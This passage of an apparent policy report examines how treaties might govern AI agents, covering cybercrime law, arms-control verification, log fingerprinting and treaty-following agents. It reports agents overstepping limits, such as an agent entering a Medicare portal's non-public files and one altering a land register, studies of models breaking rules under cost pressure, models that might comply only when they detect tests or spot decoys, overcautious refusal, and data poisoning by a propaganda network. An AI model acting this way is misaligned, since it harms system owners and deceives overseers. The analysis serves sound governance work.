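Critics of the UN Convention object most strongly to these evidence powers because they cover so many crimes. If a country punishes criticism of its ruler with five years in prison, that criticism counts as a serious crime, and the government can ask other states for data about the critic. Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that the treaty would give abusive governments another tool at a time when more of them were pursuing critics abroad. According to Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, the UN's own human rights office complained that the draft listed possible safeguards but let each state decide when and how to apply them. The digital rights group EFF (2024) also saw a risk that states would criminalise protected speech.

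Supporters answer that the convention has protections that earlier UN crime treaties lacked. One clause states that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights. Iran moved to delete it in August 2024 and lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024). A state may also refuse a request if it has good grounds to think the purpose is to punish somebody for their political opinions. The Council of Europe, whose own treaty competes with the convention, judged that the text contained the minimum safeguards necessary.

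A government's right to refuse a request for data protects people well if that government wants to protect them. It does much less to protect a dissident in a small country that depends on the government making the request. The Budapest Convention reduces this risk by reviewing countries before they join, but the UN Convention is open to every UN member.

### An agent that nobody told to break in

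Both conventions define illegal access in nearly the same way, as access to all or part of a computer system "without right", "when committed intentionally". An AI agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor has to find a human whose own intention fits the offence.

In the Medicare case, nothing published suggests that OpenAI's staff intended the agent to enter the portal's non-public files. On those facts, probably nobody committed the offence, even if the agent seemed to act deliberately.

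The answer could depend on what the operator knew. The Budapest Convention leaves the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law, and the UN text also leaves the description of offences to each state. In Germany, a person who sees a result as possible and accepts it can count as acting intentionally, while in England this offence requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. An engineer who has seen agents break into statistics sites and then runs them again with the same open internet access might therefore be guilty in Germany but not in England.

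| What happened | Does an offence cover it? |
|---|---|
| A user tells the agent to get into the portal | Yes, the user commits illegal access |
| The operator learns on Monday that the agent is inside, and lets it continue | Probably, from Monday |
| The operator knows that its agents have entered similar sites, and runs them again unchanged | Depends on national law |
| A user asks for statistics, and the agent enters without anyone expecting it | Probably not |
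| A user asks for a list of landowners, and the agent changes the register | Probably not, because interference with data also requires intent |

Rules on company liability do not close this gap. The Budapest Convention requires countries to hold a company liable if poor supervision by its managers allowed someone under its authority to commit an offence for its benefit. This seems close to what happened in 2026, but a person must still have committed the offence. The UN text similarly ties a company's liability to participation in an offence.

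States can also narrow the offence when they join. Azerbaijan has declared that it will punish illegal access only if the person breached security measures to obtain data or for another dishonest purpose. Under that version, even a person who deliberately read the files in the Medicare portal might not have committed a crime if the files needed no password.

The conventions are more useful at the start of an investigation. When E's police find a changed entry in the register, they cannot know whether a person ordered the change, but they can open a criminal case on the suspicion that someone did and ask for the agent's logs. If the logs show that nobody intended the change, E will have nobody to prosecute and may have to rely on a civil claim.

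Governments may soon add offences to the UN Cybercrime Convention. A meeting in January 2027 will consider a supplementary protocol, although the convention needs 60 parties before they can adopt one. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI. It also suggests that firms providing technical support, advertising or payment services could be liable if they should have known their services were being used for crime. Russia's much longer list includes extremism and the criminal use of AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone writes new offences.

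There is a gap for intrusions that nobody intended, and none of the proposals that Anjum and Abdalla describe is clearly aimed at it. China's "should have known" test comes closest because it would punish carelessness, but it would apply only when someone else is committing a crime.

A Council of Europe discussion paper (2024) set out plans for an instrument that would give members a common minimum standard on criminal liability and AI. Parties to the Budapest Convention can also issue guidance notes, which record a shared reading of the text without amending it. They used one to confirm that newer devices count as "computer systems", as a Council of Europe note explains. It would be much harder to use a guidance note to make careless conduct count as intentional.

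Criminal law may be the wrong main tool. Bartoli argues in *Cybersecurity and the Fight against Cybercrime* that criminal law proved insufficient against growing cyber threats, and that the EU has moved towards preventive, administrative rules to protect critical infrastructure. A treaty on agents could take the same approach by requiring states to inspect operators and fine those that fail to contain their agents. A regulator would then have to prove that an operator took poor precautions, which leave records, rather than prove what an engineer intended.

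### Voluntary norms for states

The cybercrime conventions target individuals and companies more than governments' own operations. In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states' conduct online. For example, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online, and they should respond to requests for help.

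On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling on all members to follow the norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

The norms did not stop such attacks, but they have given governments an agreed standard to cite when they accuse one another and a reason to keep meeting. In July 2025 a working group open to all UN members agreed to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026. More than 100 states have also named officials in a directory of contact points that opened in 2024. The directory may be the most useful result for governing agents, because states would need such a list to carry out a duty to warn one another about incidents. A treaty could use this directory instead of building another.

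### Where agents differ from protocols

Rules about formats should carry over to agents fairly well. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes how common protocols for connecting and paying agents are already spreading without a law. A land registry will refuse an agent whose credential it cannot read, so operators have their own reasons to adopt a common format, much as networks do. A treaty could specify only what credentials, logs and incident notices must achieve and leave their design to technical bodies.

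Institutions have not spread in the same way. Ruan also checked the public record of OpenClaw, an open system of agents and add-on skills, against 64 functions that a working society would need, such as settling disputes and enforcing rules. OpenClaw had at most 19 per cent of them. This figure is only a rough guide, because the list comes from a mid-twentieth-century theory of society and Ruan judged which functions were present. The pattern is still plausible, since developers lose customers if their agents cannot connect to others but lose few over the lack of a court for agents.

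Internet standards mostly specify how computers exchange data, whatever the data is for. Unlike a packet, an agent chooses which sites to visit and what to do when one denies it access, so it can follow every technical standard and still go where it isn't wanted. The Medicare agent, for example, must have sent requests that the portal's server could read, or it would not have obtained any files.

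The web's ways of refusing a visitor rely on the visitor's cooperation. A server can answer a request with a "forbidden" error code. The IETF's standard advises the visitor's software not to repeat the request automatically with the same credentials, but allows it to try different ones. A website can also publish a robots.txt file listing pages that automated visitors should avoid. The IETF standardised the format in 2022 and noted that the file does not control access.

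An operator whose agent ignores these signals loses little, while the website's owner is harmed, as with forged packets. Voluntary adoption is likely to fail, so a legal duty is needed. A treaty could require operators to make their agents stop after a clear refusal, unless the site's owner or a court has allowed another attempt. The Dubai conference suggests that drafters should keep this duty separate from rules about what people may publish and from claims about who manages the internet. Otherwise, governments that would accept the duty may refuse the whole treaty.

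## What arms control shows about checking compliance

If a treaty requires operators to make their agents stop after a refusal, governments will want to know whether operators in other countries obey. Verification is how treaty members check that the others comply. Arms control treaties have needed it for decades, and it has worked much better for some than for others, largely because they limit different things.

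### Verification as a detection problem

Inspectors need something to count, such as kilograms of plutonium or missile silos, and they have to be able to see it from a satellite or at least from inside the building. They also have to find a breach before it matters, so yearly visits may be enough for material that takes a year to turn into a weapon, but not for material that takes a week. The host has to accept what the visit reveals, because an inspector who counts missiles may also learn how to destroy them.

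The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating often expose the inspected country to attack. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later found that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology is deeply embedded in the economy and outsiders cannot easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which is largely true of AI agents.

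Inspectors rarely check everything, so they work with probabilities. Suppose a store holds 300 sealed containers with a kilogram of plutonium in each. A government needs about 8 kg for a bomb, so it secretly empties eight containers. If inspectors open *n* containers at random, the chance that they miss all eight is roughly (1 − *n*/300)⁸. Opening 75 gives them a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container. If each container held enough for a bomb, the government would need to empty only one. Opening 75 would then give inspectors a 25 per cent chance of finding it, and they would have to open 270 for a 90 per cent chance.

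### Four regimes and how states cheated

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970, the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ran from 2011 to February 2026.

| | NPT safeguards | Chemical convention | Biological convention | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
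| What inspectors count | Uranium and plutonium, by weight | Listed chemicals and the plants that make them | Nothing | Warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers |
| How visible it is | Reactors are easy to see, small enrichment plants are not | Plants are visible, but not what they make | A weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory | Satellites can see silos, bombers and submarines in port |
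| How soon cheating matters | Weeks to a year, depending on the material | Weeks, once a plant has the ingredients | Days to weeks, because cultures grow | Usually years, because both sides already have large arsenals |
| What inspection may reveal | Fuel and enrichment technology | Commercial recipes | Commercial and biodefence secrets | Missile and warhead design |
| Inspections | Over 3,000 checks on the ground in 2024 | About 240 industry inspections a year before the pandemic | None | 328, all before April 2020 |

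Under the NPT, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must let the IAEA check its nuclear material. Plant operators keep accounts, and inspectors compare these with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. If enough bomb-ready material for one weapon goes missing, the agency aims to notice within about a month. Its checks in 2024 covered more than 1,300 sites in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

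Inspectors caught North Korea this way in 1992. Its government said it had separated plutonium once, about 90 grams, but samples indicated it had done so several times. Iraq got further because it hid a separate programme instead of diverting the material that inspectors were counting. Part of the programme was in a complex they visited regularly, yet they learned of it only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement, now in force in more than 140 states, that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared sites.

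Inspectors can also lose access. Before American strikes in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites* (2026). That would be enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) quotes the IAEA as saying it stopped verification in Iran after 28 February 2026, when a second round of fighting began. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026) reported that by June the agency could not tell its members the stockpile's size or location.

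The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to the risk they pose and how much industry uses them. Companies declare what they make above set amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) chooses which of about 5,000 plants to inspect. Its inspectors also watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, the last of them in July 2023.

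If a member suspects a secret site, it can demand a challenge inspection. The OPCW's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, and the host must let inspectors inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The host may cover equipment unrelated to the suspicion, a practice called managed access.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, although members have had reason to. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in September 2017. Six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet-developed nerve agents that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russia, which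 denied responsibility. Governments may be reluctant because an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the one that demanded it and reveal what its spies believed.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union was a founding party, yet it expanded its weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat until 1992, and other governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors.

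Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and biodefence secrets. The first objection has some merit, because a few cells from a freezer can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, and staff can clean the equipment before inspectors arrive.

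The American and Russian treaties limited much larger objects. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated a missile defence treaty, and the Soviet government admitted this six years later. Warheads are harder to see because they sit inside the tops of missiles, so New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The inspectors chose a missile, the hosts opened its top with the warheads covered, and the inspectors counted the covered objects without seeing their design. Each missile and bomber had a unique identification number, and the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about them.

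New START had one of the most detailed inspection systems of any treaty, and it lapsed because of politics, not because the counting of weapons had failed. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. There was reportedly a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need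 to reduce nuclear risks, according to an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). That agreement does not replace the expired limits.

### Counting chips and counting agents

For checking compliance, AI chips are more like missiles than germs, because a few companies make nearly all of the advanced ones and the largest data centres are visible from space. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. According to the paper, satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because such sites need unusual cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder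 to find, since one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

An agent doesn't need a data centre of its own, and its operator can copy, change or delete it within minutes. An inspector therefore has no stable unit to count and nothing to see from outside. The agent may also do harm long before any visit, and reading its logs would expose its users' private business.

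Sampling doesn't help much either. Suppose a developer runs a million agents in a day and one of them breaks into a foreign server. An inspector who reads 10,000 logs chosen at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the break-in. This is the same problem as the store where one container holds enough material for a bomb.

On most of these points, agents are most like biological weapons, the area of arms control where verification has failed worst. Unlike a culture in a freezer, however, an agent often leaves traces in other countries when it enters servers there.

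### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Most recent research starts from chips, because inspectors can count them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks for governments: checking that a company's declared computing is what the company claims, and checking that nobody is running large computations in secret.

Baker and his co-authors propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Nobody has yet built or tested much of the technology. They think that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research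 advances, while the human layers could provide some assurance with fairly little preparation.

Their plan covers only computing that uses thousands of chips for months. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, address similar targets and assume that states may spend billions of dollars on cheating. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check limits on the research itself.

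Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals. Four would limit the computation used to train a single model, with caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. One of these would also monitor any cluster with the power of 16 H100 chips, which is far too small for satellites to find. A register of chip owners could help find some of them. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

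None of this would have revealed the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI could have declared every chip and kept within every training limit, and its agent could still have entered the portal. Checks on chips would not show what one agent did at a particular time. They might show that a company ran a model that had passed certain tests, which would help if the tests covered how agents respond to refusals.

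*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is more relevant because it deals with models in use. It rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict them, and finds commercial technology in use today for 15. The most robust is signing tool calls, in which the provider attaches a cryptographic signature to an agent's actions so that later tampering can be detected. Companies do not yet offer the stronger version, which an outsider could check without relying on the provider.

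Ansari found no method adequate against a state that runs the models itself, and controls that depend on a platform become ineffective when someone runs a downloaded model on a laptop. But Ansari notes that much of the world has no large training centres to regulate, so those countries have real influence only through rules on deployment. Affected states like Australia may well care more about deployment rules.

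| Proposal | What it would check | Would it detect a breach of rules on agents' conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Large-scale AI development | No |
| *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* | Limits on research | No |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Whether powerful chips are all under control | No |
| Baker and colleagues | Training, testing and mass deployment | Only indirectly, by showing which model a company ran |
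| Ansari | Models and agents in use | Yes, if the provider cooperates |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) falls between these groups. It proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a cluster of AI chips, as raw evidence of what the chips did. The record could help show whether an operator's log is genuine. But the cluster may produce only the text of an instruction, which a program on an ordinary server elsewhere then carries out.

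### Comparing two sets of logs

Checking compliance with a treaty on conduct could start with the victim, who has part of the evidence. In the land register case, country E's log shows that an agent changed an owner's name, and a signed credential points to the operator in country A. E asks A for the operator's log, but the operator might edit it before handing it over.

To prevent this, a treaty could require operators to send their regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the day's log every night. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole log. It reveals almost nothing about the contents, but it no longer matches the log if anyone changes a line. When E complains, the regulator in A checks the log against the fingerprint and passes on only the relevant lines. If the operator never logged the change, E's record shows the omission. E cannot easily invent an intrusion, because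 it doesn't have the key that signs the agent's requests. New START used a similar combination. Each government compared the other's declarations with its own observations, and the covers kept the warhead designs secret.

This method would catch only registered agents, and only breaches that a victim notices. A state that runs its own agents could use an unregistered one, or keep a false log from the start. To catch breaches that nobody notices, a treaty body could set up decoy statistics sites that refuse automated requests, and record which agents keep trying. This would not require access to company premises. But a decoy can test only agents whose tasks lead them to it, and a capable model might recognise the decoy.

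### A commercial and general-purpose technology

Much of the nuclear material that the IAEA counts belongs to commercial power companies. Many people overlook this when they object that comparing AI agents with nuclear weapons is misleading. They argue that governments built those weapons and hardly anyone else has a use for highly enriched uranium, whereas private companies sell AI agents that book hotels and write software. Inspecting agents might therefore seem as hopeless as inspecting spreadsheets. They are right, however, that nuclear sites are few and easy to define.

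Chemicals provide a better answer. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but it can also be turned into mustard gas in one step. Phosgene was a major killer in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and amounts that fit that purpose. Chemical companies helped to work out the inspections and hosted trial visits, and the American industry lobbied the Senate to ratify. It had a commercial reason, because from 2000 members had to stop trading chemicals on the convention's second schedule with non-members.

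The record of chemical inspections shows that inspectors can work inside a commercial industry without taking its secrets or stopping its trade. But a chemical plant stays where it is, and its pipes may hold residues for weeks, so this record doesn't show that inspectors could keep up with AI agents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes inspections of data centres as feasible today, but says they take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

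The convention's test of purpose would also work poorly for agents. OpenAI's researchers had a lawful purpose when their agent entered the Medicare portal, so a treaty with the same test would not have covered the intrusion. Drafters would do better to copy the convention's declarations and managed access. Under managed access, a regulator investigating a complaint could read the log lines about one foreign server while the company kept everything else hidden.

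### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments' longest effort to restrict autonomous software concerns weapons and takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members add a separate protocol for each type of weapon. The members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon. It covers weapons and other components that, "operating together", can identify, select and engage a target and kill someone without intervention by a person operating the system. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the components to be "functionally integrated".

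Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording may cover far more. In a network of sensors and weapons, the part that spots a target may change from one moment to the next. Since the description depends on what a system can do, it might include a sensor merely because it could feed data to an autonomous weapon. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, had called the definition in the July draft workable and warned against narrowing it. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report left out some of the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

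The members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start those negotiations. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war were enough, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

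*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account from a newsletter on the laws of war, describes how the text changed on its last night. Around two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write a text, and only then will members decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

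After 12 years, governments can roughly describe autonomy in weapons but have not agreed to restrict it. Even a binding ban would be hard to verify. A drone that waits for a person's approval and one that fires without it can have identical hardware, and the owner may be able to switch between the two with a software setting.

A treaty on AI agents could avoid part of this difficulty by prohibiting specific acts rather than capabilities. Almost any agent with internet access can probe a foreign server, so a rule based on capability would cover nearly all of them. A treaty could instead prohibit agents from continuing after a server refuses them, an act the server usually has a record of.

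## Agents designed to obey a treaty

States could also require AI agents to be designed to follow a treaty's rules. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose that governments agree on a treaty and then use only agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach it. The proposal covers agents that governments run, so it would not have covered OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal unless the treaty also obliged the United States to make its companies' agents follow the treaty.

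### From national law to treaties

Designing agents to obey a treaty extends the idea of law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) set out in *Law-Following AI*. They want agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out legal ones. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever commands them and indifferent to the law. A human official may refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prison, or report it to a newspaper. An AI henchman would do neither, and suing afterwards often fails because legal immunities protect governments and their officials.

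Older writing on the subject assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes as written. O'Keefe had applied the idea to international agreements in an earlier series of posts, also called *Law-Following AI*, arguing in one of them that lawless agents undermine agreements meant to stabilise relations between states.

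Law-following AI would impose legal duties directly on agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi would instead leave all the duties with states and build the treaty into agents as a limit on their behavior, much as AI companies already train models on written statements of principle.

### From an instruction to a refusal

Take again country A's tax authority, whose agent may search only the public pages of foreign company registers. Suppose A and country E have joined a treaty that requires agents to stop when a computer system refuses them. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a decision procedure for a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it acts. The tax agent would apply it roughly like this:

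1. It checks the goal and the plan. Reading public pages raises no problem. Then E's register blocks it, it finds a password in a leaked file, and the new plan of logging in raises a treaty issue.
2. It finds the relevant clause and lists the plausible readings. Somebody might argue that the register refused automated requests, not a visitor with a valid password.
3. If the text leaves doubt, it consults whatever else the treaty allows, such as a tribunal's rulings, and ranks the readings.
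4. It estimates how likely it is that logging in would be a breach, and compares this with the level of legal risk that the treaty accepts.
5. The risk is too high, so it refuses to log in and suggests that A's officials ask E's tax authority for the records.

The chain of thought records the decision. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of their legal judgments with those of an independent agent. E might then learn that A's agents interpret the clause the same way E's do, without learning whose taxes A is investigating. A full legal analysis before every web request would be slow and expensive, so agents could make quick judgments on routine steps and reuse stored reasoning from similar cases.

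The case for such a treaty depends on four claims: agents can read treaty terms reliably, developers can make them comply, other states can confirm that the agent in use is the compliant one, and states gain more from the commitment than they lose in freedom.

### Can agents read a treaty?

A model can now process a long treaty and much of the case law on it at once. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite an experiment in which AI-written briefs were entered anonymously in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading student contest in international law. The briefs scored from average to superior, and the judges liked their organisation better than their legal analysis.

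*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Each judge decided an appeal by a military chief convicted of aiding war crimes. Half were given a precedent that supported the conviction and half one that pointed to reversal, and the defendant was either remorseful or contemptuous of the tribunal. The human judges tended to favour the remorseful defendant, although remorse had no legal relevance. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done, and other models mostly did the same. Rival states would probably see this adherence to precedent as an advantage. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are much more capable.

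A model can reach a plausible answer by the wrong method. Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, two American scholars of international law, found that models could correctly describe how to establish a rule of customary law. But when they pressed the models on how they had reached their own answers, they found that the models had searched the general literature, including reports by nonprofits, instead of looking at what states do. An agent's written reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to how it decided. Training that rewards answers people like can also push a model towards a strained reading that suits its own government.

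Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that states could test agents on many cases until every state accepts the answers, since people trust judges without being able to read their minds. That is reasonable for clear rules but much less so for rules that require weighing one thing against another. In *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of 136 military scenarios, models' compliance with the laws of war ranged from 31 to 92 per cent. Even advanced models sometimes misjudged proportionality, which requires weighing expected harm to civilians against military advantage. A ban on continuing after a refusal should be easier to apply.

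### Can developers make agents comply?

AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues take this as a sign that the companies consider law-following agents a reasonable goal.

Agents do not always follow such instructions when their ordinary work conflicts with them. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation in their instructions required certified suppliers for large purchases, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for toner that others sold for $2,800. With a firmly worded rule and no other pressure, ten of the twelve complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied only 34 per cent of the time. Some models kept complying under pressure, but a manager's request to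 save money also led to many violations. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent. In 96 per cent of violations the model mentioned the rule it was breaking, so it had rarely overlooked the rule.

Copying a treaty into an agent's instructions is therefore not enough. The results also suggest keeping penalties out of the text that agents read, because some models treat a fine as a price. Maas and Olasunkanmi want the agent to consider only whether an action is lawful, not the consequences of a breach for its government.

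Agents can also break a rule because they fail to check the facts. In *Copyright-Bench* by Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026), agents chose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations from a collection in which half were free to use. Only the file information showed which pictures were free. A reminder to respect copyright reduced violations, but agents given the reminder still chose protected pictures substantially more often than people did.

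Both studies used general-purpose models that nobody had trained to obey the rule in question, and most of those in the purchasing study were cheaper models that anyone can download. Models trained to obey the rule might do much better. A separate program that blocks forbidden actions, whatever the agent concludes, might also do much better, though this works only for actions that a simple program can recognise.

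### Can other states confirm it?

A government can inspect its own agents, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) that it should do so before giving them any public power. Inspecting another country's agents is harder. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest checking that the model in a data centre has the same weights as an approved version, and using sealed hardware that can prove which software it is running. They also mention secure sites where companies already let foreign governments inspect source code.

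These checks could show that an approved agent is running, but they could not rule out unapproved ones. A could keep compliant agents in its tax office and run a few that would break the treaty from a hidden site or through a friendly company. Maas and Olasunkanmi answer that large data centres are hard to hide, but a handful of agents does not need one. A model might also follow the treaty only when it detects a test, and inspectors would then approve a model that does not reliably comply. Developers replace their models often, and each new version would need approval. This is the least well supported of the four claims.

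### What would states gain and give up?

Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that agents willing to break a treaty for their government are a problem even when that government is honest. If an agent breaks a treaty to its government's advantage, other states cannot tell whether anybody ordered it and may assume the worst. They cite experiments in which people who delegated a task found ways to encourage cheating without asking for it outright, and machines complied more often than human helpers did. A government whose agents cannot break the treaty could make a believable promise to follow it and perhaps accept fewer intrusive inspections.

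In return, it would give up the option of breaching the treaty quickly or secretly. It might also lose the ability to take some lawful actions. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to fire at a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it. They also note that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules.

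The exchange looks best for acts that a government does not expect to need, such as attacks on hospitals. A treaty with a withdrawal clause would also let a state leave openly and then change its agents. But the benefit depends on verification, because a state that cannot confirm which agents its rival runs may be restraining only itself.

### Scanning a foreign hospital

Suppose A and E also agree that their agents shall not engage in "interference with critical infrastructure", and an annex lists hospitals. A's cybersecurity agency learns that criminals are exploiting a flaw in a common hospital program. It asks its agent to scan a hospital's network in E and warn the staff if the flaw is present. The scan, which nobody at the hospital knows about, sends a connection request to each machine and records which programs respond.

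To interpret a treaty, the agent would use the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The convention's rules of interpretation are customary law, so they apply even to states outside it, such as the United States. Under Article 31, the reader must interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The reader must also consider the parties' later agreements and practice, and other international rules that apply between them.

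| What the agent considers | Reading that allows the scan | Reading that forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | To interfere is to disrupt, and the hospital keeps working | To interfere is also to meddle uninvited |
| Context | Another article bans unauthorised access, so interference must mean something else | Another article bans damage, so interference must include harmless acts |
| Object and purpose | The preamble wants hospitals to keep running, and the warning helps | The preamble also wants trust between the parties, and secret scans reduce it |
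| Later practice | E did not object to similar scans last year | E may not have noticed them, and silence alone does not prove agreement |
| Other rules | In the Budapest Convention, system interference means seriously hindering a computer's functioning | That definition is for criminal offences, and scans can crash old medical devices |

If the meaning is still ambiguous, Article 32 lets the agent consult the negotiating records. The records may show only that the delegates discussed security scans and could not agree. Two honest agents could therefore reach opposite answers without either favouring its own government.

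They would probably agree if the facts were a little different. Both should allow the scan if the hospital had asked for it, and both should refuse if the agent meant to prove the flaw by using it to log in. In the original case the cautious reading seems better, because the agent can warn the hospital about the flaw without scanning anything. But too much caution can also do harm. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models refuse to help people get around even unjust or absurd rules, and an agent with that tendency might turn down a hospital that was asking for help during an attack.

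Governments may not want neutral agents. Their lawyers often look for a defensible reading of a treaty that favours their side, not the one a neutral judge would choose. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect states to want their agents to do some of the same, and to tolerate small differences in how agents behave. For hospitals the difference might not be small, since A's agents could be scanning E's wards while E's agents stayed out of A's.

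The drafters could avoid the dispute by defining "interference" to include any scan without the owner's consent, since Article 31 lets parties give a term a special meaning. Agents can handle far longer and more detailed treaties than diplomats usually write, but diplomats would still have to agree on the details.

Evidence of later practice also needs protection against fabrication. A pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda has published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence the output of AI models. Someone could similarly publish false reports that governments tolerate hospital scans. The agents should therefore accept such evidence only from a collection of documents that the parties have authenticated.

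### Who answers for a misreading, and who corrects it

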